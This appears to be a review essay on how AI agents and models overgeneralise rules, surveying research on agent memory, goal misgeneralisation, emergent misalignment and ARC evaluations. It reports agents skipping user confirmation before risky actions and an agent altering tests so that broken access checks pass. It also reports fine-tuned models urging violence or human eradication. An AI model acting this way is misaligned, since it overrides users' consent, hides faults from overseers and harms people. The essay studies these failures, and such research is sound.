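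On Gaia2, the agent did better with lessons from its failures than with lessons from its successes. It learned from an ordinary mix of tasks and knew which attempts had failed. Some failures came from small mistakes in tasks it could almost do, such as entering a name where the tool needed an address, and a lesson can correct mistakes like that. But an agent that fails a task every time may lack something it can't learn from its own record.

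### Lessons that agents ignore

In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents use what they retrieve by altering the contents of four memory systems, including ExpeL and ReasoningBank. If an agent relies on a record or lesson, changing it should change what the agent does. The researchers shuffled the steps in raw records, emptied the records, or replaced them with records of unrelated tasks. They also corrupted the lessons, emptied them, or replaced them with irrelevant advice or strings of symbols.

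Altering the raw records usually lowered success substantially, while altering the lessons usually made little difference. Larger models relied on the lessons no more than smaller ones did. Altering lessons also made little difference in ReasoningBank, which stores only lessons, so distraction by the raw records does not fully explain the result. Removing ReasoningBank's lessons lowered success on all four websites in the test, but replacing them with irrelevant text or symbols had little effect and sometimes improved the results slightly.

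A drop in performance after removing a lesson does not prove that the lesson's content was helping. A better test replaces the lesson with an irrelevant one of the same length and format. The Gaia2 results include a partial comparison of this kind. GPT-5-mini reached 53.8% with 40 to 60 randomly chosen lessons, a gain of 5.5 points, compared with a gain of 7.8 points from well-chosen lessons. But the random lessons still concerned the same applications, so their content may have helped too.

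Zhao, Wang and colleagues give three reasons why agents ignore lessons. Many lessons are too vague to guide a particular action. Models also give most weight to the latest steps of the current task, and the lessons had little measured influence on their output. Some tasks need no lessons, because the model already knows enough. On one set of 100 questions, ExpeL answered 62 correctly with its normal memory and between 63 and 65 with altered records or lessons.

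When lessons do influence an agent, they can cause harm. The team examined website tasks that agents solved without lessons but failed with them. In most of these cases, Qwen3-32B drifted from the user's request toward a goal that the lesson suggested. Gemini 2.5 Flash more often relied on outdated assumptions about a page or drew conclusions without checking. The phone agent that transferred customers too early also followed its lesson closely, which, unlike vague advice, gave an exact number of attempts and a specific action.

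Raw records have limits too. They helped ExpeL more than rules did in ALFWorld, where many tasks call for similar sequences of actions that an agent can copy. They did not help on Gaia2, perhaps because its tasks are longer and combine the tools in more varied ways. An agent with a record still has to work out which parts apply to the new task.

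## How overgeneral rules arise and persist

An agent that carries the wrong parts of a record into a new task has an *overgeneral rule*, one that it applies to situations in which the rule is wrong. Three different faults can produce such a rule, and the misdirected email could lead to any of them:

- The writer *drops a scope condition*. "Check filled-in fields before an irreversible act" becomes "check filled-in fields", and the writer starts rereading search boxes.
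- The writer *ties the rule to the wrong feature*. The message went to a business contact, so the writer takes care with business contacts and goes on trusting the program with everyone else.
- The writer *adopts a broader disposition than the case required*. A mishap with one address leaves the writer suspicious of online banking and train timetables.

The faults need different repairs. The writer can restore a dropped condition. A wrong feature goes unnoticed until a case has either it or the right feature without the other. An overbroad disposition could appear almost anywhere, so it is hard to know where to look. Agents' written lessons contain the first two faults, and a simplified domain theory like the one about cups can also leave out a condition.

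### Feedback outside its scope

In *RLVF*, an early controlled study of dropped conditions, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) gave a language model one-sentence feedback meant only for some situations, such as a request not to use emojis in emails to one's boss. They wrote half of the 100 pieces of feedback themselves and generated the rest with GPT-4. One piece was a request for code without explanations in answer to specific Python questions. A request for a basic queue in Python is in scope for this feedback. A question about good C++ libraries for trees is *near-scope*, because it resembles the in-scope requests but the feedback does not cover it. A question about the Haitian revolution is out of scope.

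Their training method, C3PO, has three steps:

1. GPT-4 lists kinds of request to which the feedback could apply, then writes in-scope and near-scope prompts for each. Unrelated prompts come from an existing dataset.
2. The model answers all the prompts, then revises its in-scope answers to follow the feedback.
3. Training makes the model prefer the revised answers in scope and reproduce its original answers everywhere else.

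The quantity that training minimises has a term for each group of prompts:

L = L(prefer revisions, in scope) + λ₁ L(copy originals, unrelated) + λ₂ L(copy originals, near-scope)

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly training protects the old behaviour.

The table compares C3PO with other methods, all applied to Mistral-7B, a small open model. The in-scope score is 1 if the model follows the feedback much better than before. The out-of-scope score measures change in either direction on near-scope and unrelated prompts, so 0 is ideal. GPT-4 did most of the scoring.

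| Method | In scope | Out of scope | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Feedback in the prompt, with reasoning about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Training to imitate the revisions | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Training to imitate revisions in scope and originals elsewhere | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| Training to prefer the revisions, with no protection elsewhere | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
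| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.71 |

The prompt told the model to apply the feedback only where it was relevant, yet the feedback still changed many other answers. Having the model first reason about whether the feedback was relevant halved this unwanted effect, but the model then also followed the feedback less where it did apply. C3PO kept most of the feedback's intended effect while changing other answers much less. Stephan and colleagues could also train the model on two pieces of feedback separately and add the parameter changes together with almost no loss.

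C3PO depends on GPT-4 to determine where each piece of feedback stops applying. If GPT-4 puts that boundary in the wrong place, training will reproduce the error in the smaller model.

### Preferences and permissions in memory

Stronger models still misjudge when a stored user preference applies. *PairPref* (2026) tests this with pairs of situations, one in which a preference should guide the answer and one in which the circumstances rule it out. In a multiple-choice test with 16 stored memories, Gemini 3.5 Flash used the preference in 78.9% of the situations where it applied and 22.9% of those where it did not. Filtering memories by relevance hardly helps, because a preference can be on topic and still not apply. A relevance filter accepted the preference in both situations for 98.6% of the pairs.

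*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) traced how a condition gets lost between a conversation and a later action. An agent carried out a small coding chore, such as deleting an old to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, a scripted user replied that it didn't need to keep asking, and the agent wrote a note for future sessions. In a new session, the agent received a simulated high-stakes task in which it should have checked with the user before acting.

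The condition can disappear at two points. In *write-time* overgeneralisation, the note covers more situations than the conversation justified. In *read-time* overgeneralisation, the agent applies the note to situations the note doesn't cover. Suppose the agent has permission to act without asking only during clean-up chores, and nine in ten later tasks are something else. If the agent follows its notes exactly, it will apply the note "during clean-up, don't ask" correctly, but with the note "don't ask" it will wrongly skip the question in 90% of tasks.

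Most notes omitted the condition, and 93% of the 599 notes from five Claude models were broader than the user's instruction, by an average of about two levels on a five-level scale. The table shows how often each model acted without asking in 100 everyday scenarios, involving matters such as housing or immigration, even though all its notes came from coding chores.

| Model | No memory | Full transcript of the chore | Own note |
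|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 33.7% | 79.0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 22.6% | 57.6% |
| Sonnet 5 | 10.9% | 13.7% | 39.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 17.0% | 16.1% |
| Fable 5 | 1.3% | 2.9% | 4.8% |

A transcript preserves the original context, so the errors in that column are read-time errors. For most models, the note added many more errors. Checking the wording of notes would not catch all of these errors, because notes that a judge rated as fairly narrow led to unsafe actions almost as often as the broadest notes (79% against 86%). The scenarios were designed to expose harm, so these figures are not estimates of how often such errors happen in ordinary use.

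Agents misapplied their own procedures in the same way. In ten practice sessions, an agent repaired outdated tests for correct code. It then faced 50 cases in which the test was correct and the code, a safeguard such as an access check, was broken. In 82% of attempts with its notes, Sonnet 5 altered the test so that it no longer detected the fault, compared with 3% without them. The procedure "Update the failing test" worked only when the code was correct, and the agent had stopped checking whether it was.

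### The coin at the end of the level

A rule tied to the wrong feature can work perfectly throughout training. The best-known example is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

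*CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent trained on 100,000 levels in which "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" always earned the same reward. More levels of the same kind could not have distinguished the two rules. When the coins were later moved, the agent collected 59.1% of them, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. An agent that ignores the coin will often run into it by accident, and the trained agent's small advantage may come from better avoidance of monsters and lava.

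Varying the coin's position during training helped. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement from placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere else. But how much variation an agent needs depends on the task. In a maze where the agent had to find cheese near the upper right corner, it kept using location as a guide until the cheese's position varied over quite a large region.

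Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a substitute goal when it is simpler than the real one or brings rewards more often. An unintended bias can also affect which goal an agent learns. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. This is an error only if the designer cared about shape, and nothing in the training indicated that.

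Observers face the same ambiguity when they try to work out which rule an agent has learned. The CoinRun agent might have learned to head for the tall wall at the end of each level, or simply to move right. The original runs fitted both rules, but further experiments favoured "move right".

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Training can also change a model's behaviour far beyond the task, even when a narrow rule would fit the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues describe fine-tuning GPT-4o, or training it further on a small specialised dataset, to answer coding requests with insecure code. When people then asked the model about other subjects, it sometimes suggested violence as a way to make quick money or argued for eradicating humanity. The team called this effect *emergent misalignment*.

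They compared insecure code with two control datasets, one of secure code and one of insecure code that users had requested for an educational purpose. Training on either control did not have this effect. The team concluded that the training data must implicitly convey malicious intent. They also distinguished the effect from a model ceasing to refuse harmful requests.

The rate depended heavily on the model and the form of the prompt. In later experiments, the team fine-tuned base models, which have been pretrained but not yet trained to act as assistants. When the prompt labelled the speakers "user" and "assistant", 58.2% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 2.6% after secure code. When the labels described two users instead, the figures fell to 5.6% and 1.6%.

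OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the same kind of spread after training on bad advice in various domains, but not after training on good advice. The educational control has not always worked as well as in the original study. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), six models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers between 1.8% and 5.3% of the time, while two trained on the educational version did so 6.3% and 7.3% of the time. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely, so these results do not show that educational data is worse, but they weaken the argument from intent.

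### What predicts the spread

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues reported in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (June 2026) that misalignment usually rose as a model fitted its narrow training data more closely. They varied how the size of the training steps changed over time, but found no clear case of a model that learned risky financial advice equally well without becoming broadly misaligned. A model's internal response to a question before fine-tuning also predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in how harmless its answers were afterwards.

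Training can cause misalignment even without harmful content. Researchers trained models on human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the most upvoted ones also caused some.

Distance from the training data also matters. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared a model's internal representations of 822 test prompts with its average representation of the training prompts, both measured before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, prompts farther from that average tended to draw less harmful answers. The mean rank correlation was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering. This resembles the decline with distance in Shepard's experiments. However, the researchers averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the best-performing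 layer of each network, so distance is a weaker guide to any single answer. Distance also failed to predict the large changes caused by rewording a question or adding a few random tokens.

The form of the data also had a strong effect. When Li and colleagues rewrote the same content as code instead of advice, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. The choice of examples can matter just as much. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), training on one selected 5% of the harmful data led to a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while training on another 5% led to a rate of only 20%.

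### Comparison with benign controls

Most of these rates come from asking a model a few open-ended questions and having another language model judge the answers. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues proposed a stricter method in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026). Before and after fine-tuning, they test a model on 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. They leave out items from the training domain, because a model that has learned to give bad medical advice can be expected to give more of it. They also measure whether the model has become less capable or less coherent, since a confused answer can look like a malicious one.

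Twelve of the 13 datasets had a control model, trained on the same prompts with good answers. The controls barely changed, which suggests that the test prompts themselves did not draw out the bad behaviour.

For each behaviour, the score is the increase in the misaligned rate divided by the room it had to increase:

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If the rate rises from 10% to 28%, Δ is 0.18/0.90 = 0.20. Averaged over all datasets and behaviours, Δ ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Both extremes are hard to interpret because the fine-tuning method may have modified too little of Qwen's unusual architecture, and Ministral's scores on capability tests also fell by 6.7 percentage points.

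The eight models trained on insecure code averaged 0.00 on the eight questions from the original study, yet their discrimination score rose by 0.18. A single rate can therefore fail to reflect a change in behaviour, or differences between models. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions, the largest gap on any one behaviour was typically 0.28, four times what resampling the test items would produce. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, so some of these differences may not recur.

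### Competing explanations

Researchers still dispute what causes emergent misalignment. One explanation is that pretraining gives a model representations of many kinds of character, and fine-tuning on harmful answers strengthens the villainous ones. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found internal features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation that became more active after such fine-tuning. Strengthening a single feature in an ordinary model produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and adjusting features in misaligned models returned their rates nearly to normal. They traced the features to web texts about villains and domination.

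These interventions show that the features can control the behaviour, but not that fine-tuning always works through them. Li and colleagues instructed ordinary models to act evil and found almost no consistent relation between how harmful an answer was and its distance from the training data (an average correlation of −0.08, against −0.75 for fine-tuned models). They also tested whether all misaligned models share one internal direction. Models trained on medical and financial advice had similar directions, but a model trained on insecure code had a different one. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the insecure-code direction raised the misalignment rate from 4.5% to 15.3%, whereas removing the model's own direction lowered it to 1.3%.

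Another explanation is that a general rule is easier to learn. According to the summary of their work in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), Soligo and colleagues argue that models learn a general tendency to misbehave because it fits the training data better and is more stable than a rule restricted to one task. Zhang and colleagues' failure to find a narrow alternative is consistent with this. If Soligo and colleagues are right, emergent misalignment would be a case of simplicity bias, because "misbehave" is a simpler rule than "misbehave only when writing code".

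*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) instead attributes the effect to fine-tuning that erodes a model's earlier safety training. But base models, which have had no safety training, also became misaligned in Betley and colleagues' experiments, so erosion may be only part of the cause in assistants. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) suggests another factor, training a model to give answers that contradict its own beliefs. It builds on evidence that invalid solutions to mathematics problems can make a model more malicious.

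Several of these causes could operate together. Domingues and colleagues point out that the explanations make competing predictions, but that researchers have supported each one with different data, models and training methods. Testing them all on the same fine-tuned models would compare them more fairly.

It is also unclear how easily a broad disposition can be removed. In OpenAI's experiments, 200 benign examples fully suppressed the misalignment that followed training on insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similarly quick recovery but attributes it largely to differences in the length of the training answers. In work by Dubiński and colleagues, cited in *Knowingly Wrong*, further benign training hid the misalignment from general tests, but prompts resembling the original training data still brought it out.

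### How a deleted rule comes back

Deleting a faulty rule from an agent's memory is easy, but someone first has to notice the fault, and very vague rules rarely cause a clear failure. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) examines ExpeL's rule list after 200 rounds of updates on household tasks. The top rule, with 99 votes, advised the agent to prioritise actions that advance its current subgoal and to check prerequisites. An agent's experience is unlikely to contradict such advice, so the rule stays on the list even though it gives almost no guidance about what to do next.

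Deleting a faulty rule may not be enough either. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a loop that they call *error reproduction*:

1. An agent stores a faulty rule and follows it.
2. The records of its later tasks contain the actions that the rule caused.
3. A language model reads those records and draws a new rule from them, which contains the same error.

The phone-support agent's lesson was to transfer a customer after three unsuccessful explanations, so its records will show it doing that. If an operator deletes the lesson, a model that summarises the records may conclude that this is the normal procedure and write the lesson again.

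Wang and colleagues split the risk in one round of rule-writing into three probabilities. Let q be the probability that the model reads a record made under a faulty rule, α the probability that the new rule is then faulty too, and η the probability that the system stores that rule. The probability of all three is qαη. With invented values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, it is 0.1 per round. If the rounds were independent and the values stayed the same, the chance of storing at least one faulty rule this way within ten rounds would be 65%. Deleting the original rule leaves the old records and any rules already derived from them in place. A system can prevent the loop by excluding the affected records or rejecting every faulty rule, since either reduces the product to zero.

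### Keeping records and discarding rules

Their remedy, *Anti-Persistence*, stores only records of tasks and their outcomes. For each new task, the agent retrieves similar records and either reads them directly, extracts patterns of action from successes, works out a broader strategy from successes, or writes warnings based on failures. When the task ends, it discards any guidance it wrote.

To choose among the four, the agent retrieves up to ten similar past attempts. It averages the results for each option, giving more weight to close and recent matches, and subtracts a small penalty for writing guidance. It then adds a bonus of 0.5√(ln N / n), where N is the number of attempts retrieved and n is the number that used the option. With ten attempts, an option used twice gets a bonus of 0.54 and one used four times gets 0.38, so the agent keeps trying options it has used less often.

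Wang and colleagues tested the method with three models on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks, then attempted held-out tasks with its memory frozen. The table gives success rates averaged over three runs. Reflexion is an earlier method that stores an agent's written reflections on its attempts.

| Model and benchmark | Records only | Rules only | Records and rules | Reflexion | Anti-Persistence |
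|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 41.6% | 42.7% | 33.3% | 46.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 45.3% | 37.3% | 35.3% | 45.3% | 46.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout, ScienceWorld | 20.0% | 18.9% | 7.2% | 22.8% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 84.4% | 84.7% | 81.9% | 87.3% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 50.7% | 38.3% | 47.0% | 47.3% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 43.8% | 34.0% | 36.3% | 33.9% | 52.6% |
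| Gemma-4-31B, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.3% | 98.0% | 97.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B, WebShop | 48.0% | 45.3% | 51.3% | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B, ScienceWorld | 51.7% | 46.7% | 56.3% | 44.5% | 54.1% |

Anti-Persistence did best in seven of the nine settings and averaged 59.9%, compared with 53.5% for records alone. With Gemma, Reflexion did slightly better on ALFWorld, and storing both records and rules did slightly better on ScienceWorld, where Anti-Persistence's results varied considerably between runs. Anti-Persistence also needed the fewest model calls on average, partly because the agent sometimes used records without writing any guidance.

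The main comparison changes several things at once, including how the agent chooses its guidance. A more direct test kept the method the same but stored the guidance for later tasks. Success fell in all four settings tested, from 54.7% to 26.7% for Llama on ALFWorld but only from 96.0% to 92.7% for Qwen. Storing guidance was therefore harmful in these settings, but error reproduction may not be the reason. Guidance written for one task may suit the next one badly even if it never leads to another rule.

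The evidence for the loop itself is only correlational. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule as suspect if agents did at least five percentage points worse on tasks where they retrieved it than on tasks where they didn't. In most of six settings, rules derived from records made under a suspect rule were more likely to be suspect themselves, and the largest gap was 55 points. But hard tasks could produce the same pattern, because agents do worse on them whichever rules they retrieve, and the records of those tasks lead to more rules for hard tasks. The team also lacked the group sizes needed to judge how uncertain the gaps are. A stronger test would plant a known error in one copy of an agent's memory, delete it after several tasks, and check whether it reappears there more often than it arises in an identical copy that never contained it.

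Anti-Persistence would not fully prevent such a return, because temporary guidance still affects the actions that are recorded. Full transcripts also led some of Liang and colleagues' agents to skip confirmation, so an agent can draw an overly broad rule from an accurate record each time it reads that record.

Discarding every rule also loses the good ones. An agent that relied on stored rules raised its WebShop success rate from 38.7% to 46.0% when GPT-5.5 screened new rules before they were stored. But adding the screened rules to Anti-Persistence lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%. Wang and colleagues leave open when outside verification would justify keeping a rule.

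## Testing whether a system has grasped the rule

People usually verify a rule by trying it on new cases and counting successes. A success supports the rule only if the system would probably have failed without it. The system may instead have remembered the answer or followed a *shortcut*, a different rule that gives the same answers in the cases tested. The lesson may also have made the system more careful, as almost any advice might.

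### Four cases for the email lesson

Suppose we want to test whether an agent has grasped a lesson it stored, "check any field that software filled in before an irreversible act". In each case below, software has filled in a field. The columns show what the agent would do if it followed the lesson and what it would do if something else explained its behaviour.

| Test case | Follows the lesson | Remembers Martin's address | Checks all messages | Checks everything |
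|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message to Martin | Check | Check | Check | Check |
| Message to Aisha | Check | Don't check | Check | Check |
| Bank payment | Check | Don't check | Don't check | Check |
| Web search | Don't check | Don't check | Don't check | Check |

Repeating the original mishap doesn't show what the agent learned, because all four columns agree. The message to Aisha changes the surface details but keeps the rule the same, so it exposes an agent that only remembers Martin. The shortcut and the rule give different answers for the payment. A search is easy to undo, so the rule doesn't call for a check. An agent that checks anyway is either cautious about everything or has dropped the condition that limits checks to irreversible acts.

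A lesson can also improve results just by making an agent try harder, and this needs a separate control because the agent can try harder without checking harmless fields. Suppose the agent catches 40 of 100 wrong entries without a lesson and 70 with one. The tester then replaces the lesson with an irrelevant one of the same length, or shuffles the lessons so that each task comes with another task's lesson. If the agent now catches 60, then 20 of the 30 extra catches came from having any advice at all, and 10 from the lesson's content.

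Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, tested models where a rule and a shortcut lead to different answers. They described fictional languages whose rules go against common patterns in ordinary text and gave the models no sample sentences. A model that only continued familiar patterns would tend to answer wrongly. For every rule, at least one model clearly followed the description, though performance varied widely. Because the models were given the rules, the experiment tests whether they can follow an unfamiliar rule, but not whether they can infer one from a single case.

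### The ARC puzzles

The best-known tests of drawing a rule from a few cases are the puzzles of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, one before and one after some change. The solver has to work out the unstated rule behind the change and produce the exact "after" grid for a new "before" grid. In one puzzle of this kind, the rule is to remove the top and bottom objects.

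Many rules fit a few pairs of grids, so the puzzles have a single answer only for a solver with the right inductive bias. Chollet wanted that bias to be close to what people are born with, such as a tendency to see objects, count them and notice simple spatial relations, along with a preference for simple combinations of these.

A 2024 competition offered a grand prize for scoring above 85% on the original puzzles, and the best entry reached about 54%. Soon afterwards, a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on a different set of 100 puzzles. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning entry in the latest competition, announced on 4 December 2026, solved 91.25% of the private puzzles in the harder ARC-AGI-2. The winning score a year earlier was 24.03%.

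ARC-AGI-3, which opened in March 2026, replaces the grids with interactive environments in which, according to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, agents must adapt as they go. Agents aren't told the rules or even the goal. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's launch paper, people could solve every environment, and frontier models scored under 1%.

Scores since then depend heavily on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test. The standard harness lets a model choose which notes to carry forward. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with this harness in September. The same model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness, according to Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026). In November its successor became the first model to reach 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3,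 mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz gives the standard-harness scores for that month in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

| System | Standard harness | Harness adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 79% | – |

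In the separate competition for open-source systems that run offline, the winning entry reached 72.56% in December.

The score therefore measures a model together with its harness, so models can be compared fairly only on the same harness. On either harness, the rise from under 1% in eight months is large. The compact notes GPT-6 Astra writes while playing are more direct evidence that it works out rules. They describe how an environment works, including the orientation of a hub, the lengths of its mechanisms and which control performs which operation. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) quotes ARC Prize's description of these notes and its finding that the model outdid people on 96% of levels. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, calls the system impressive but thinks it is unknown how robust the ability is. As with the controls for the email lesson, one could test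 this by changing the controls or lengths in a familiar environment and seeing whether the model revises its notes.

### Asking for the rule

A score based on finished grids does not show which rule produced them. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) addressed this by grouping simpler puzzles by concept, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". A solver that succeeds across many variations of a concept is less likely to be using a shortcut. People did much better than the programs of the time, and *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) still found a large gap between people and GPT-4.

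Later models closed that gap in accuracy. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave three of these models all 480 ConceptARC test grids, asked for the rule as well as the answer, and sorted the rules by hand. An *intended* rule uses the concept the designers had in mind. An *unintended* rule fits the examples in some other way, and a wrong rule does not fit them. The rule columns below cover only the grids that the model answered correctly.

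| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's. If credit required both the right grid and the intended rule, o3 would score 55%. People would score between 54% and 68%, depending on how many of their unclear or missing rules were the intended ones.

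Many unintended rules relied on the format in which the models received the puzzles, where each grid was a table of numbers from 0 to 9 that stood for colours. In the puzzle about the top and bottom objects, Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number and remove the first two. This rule fits the examples but gave the wrong grid for the new case. People saw coloured pictures, so they had no colour numbers to use, and nobody has tested whether they would take such shortcuts if they did.

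In a small preliminary study, Beger and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.2 depended on the digits that encode the ordinary ARC puzzles. They replaced each digit with a symbol, such as "?" for 1, which leaves every intended rule unchanged. Over two runs, accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 fell from 77.2% and 80.8% with digits to 63.2% and 67.1% with symbols, and accuracy on ARC-AGI-2 fell from about 23% to about 15%. The researchers conclude that the model had come to rely too heavily on the usual encoding. Grids of punctuation may also be harder for a model to read, but in either case the score depended on the choice of symbols, which should not matter.

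Accuracy can also understate what a model has grasped. When o3 received pictures, it stated the intended rule 40.0% of the time but produced the right grid only 29.2% of the time, so it often identified the rule but failed to apply it correctly.

A stated rule is imperfect evidence of what a model has grasped. The grid agreed with the model's stated rule in more than 90% of the cases the team examined, but a model could still have found the answer another way and described it afterwards. The rules also varied when each model attempted 48 test cases three times. A model's rule fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of the cases.

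### Many uses of one rule

Another way to check whether a system that produces the correct grid has grasped the rule is to give it other tasks that use the same rule. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) tested five uses of the rule behind each of 400 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The model had to write a program that carries out the rule, judge whether five pairs of grids follow it, invent a new pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from an "after" grid to a possible "before" grid.

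The five models in the test, which included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced the right grid for 63% to 89% of the puzzles but passed all five further tests for only 21% to 58%. On 50 new handmade puzzles, no model passed all five more than 8% of the time. Kimi K2.5 was the weakest at producing grids but passed all five tests almost twice as often as MiniMax M2.5.

Some of this drop occurs because small chances of failure on each test add up over five tests. The models also often used little reasoning effort, and their results varied from run to run. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but on only 146 in both runs.

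Beger and colleagues also report that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. When a model had written a program that solved the puzzle's examples and test, and then made a mistake in another use, the program agreed with the mistaken answer only 21.1% of the time. A low figure is close to inevitable, because a correct program will rarely produce a wrong answer. The more important finding is that a model able to write the program still made such mistakes. Each use began in a fresh conversation, so the model could not see its program and may have inferred a different rule the second time. The team leaves a formal study of people to future work, so it is unclear how large a drop to expect from someone who understands the rules.

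Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, kept the usual task but tested each rule on more grids. They generated 1,600 new puzzles, each with three examples and ten test grids. The best of the eight open models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one test grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. With a single test grid per puzzle, it would have scored about 63%, and many of those successes would have been on puzzles whose rules it could not apply consistently.

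A model can fail one grid in ten and still have the right rule, because every cell in a grid has to match. A solver that knows the rule and gets each of 100 cells right 99.5% of the time would produce a perfect grid only 61% of the time. But there can also be too few examples to determine the rule. The team trained a small network from scratch on the three examples from each puzzle, and it solved all ten test grids in 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples from each, it solved all ten in 58.3% of the puzzles, more than any of the pretrained models did with three.

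Mondorf and colleagues also examined how Qwen3.5-27B represents the puzzles internally. Puzzles that require the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, tended to have similar representations even when they looked different. Concepts such as "inside and outside" organised the representations less strongly. This suggests that the model forms abstractions, though they partly differ from the ones the puzzles' designers had in mind. The researchers have not shown that the model relies on these representations when it solves a puzzle.

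### Kripke's problem and school mathematics

However many answers a test collects, some rule other than the intended one will also fit them all. The philosopher Saul Kripke, interpreting Wittgenstein, imagined someone who has never added a number as large as 57 and who now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" the person has always meant *quus*, which is the same as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Every earlier sum the person has done fits both rules. Goodman's "grue" raises a similar problem about what observations support, whereas Kripke asks what makes it true that someone was following one rule and not another.

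In October 2026, Barman, Naim and Asher applied this argument to language models in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*. They argue that good scores on a finite set of cases, even unusual ones, cannot establish that a model has acquired the rule. They therefore test separately whether it can form a general rule and whether it can apply one. They paired each of 214 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, with a new problem that has the same structure but different numbers and a different setting.

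In one pair, Janet produces 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. In the other, a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks a day, sets aside 89 and 53, and sells the rest for $17 each. The test has three parts:

1. *Direct solving.* The model solves the laboratory problem on its own.
2. *Abstraction.* The model reads the problem about Janet, with a letter for each quantity, and writes a general expression. Any expression algebraically equivalent to (a − b − c)d counts as correct.
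3. *Transfer.* The model receives its own expression and the laboratory's numbers, and calculates the answer, which is (347 − 89 − 53) × 17 = 3,485.

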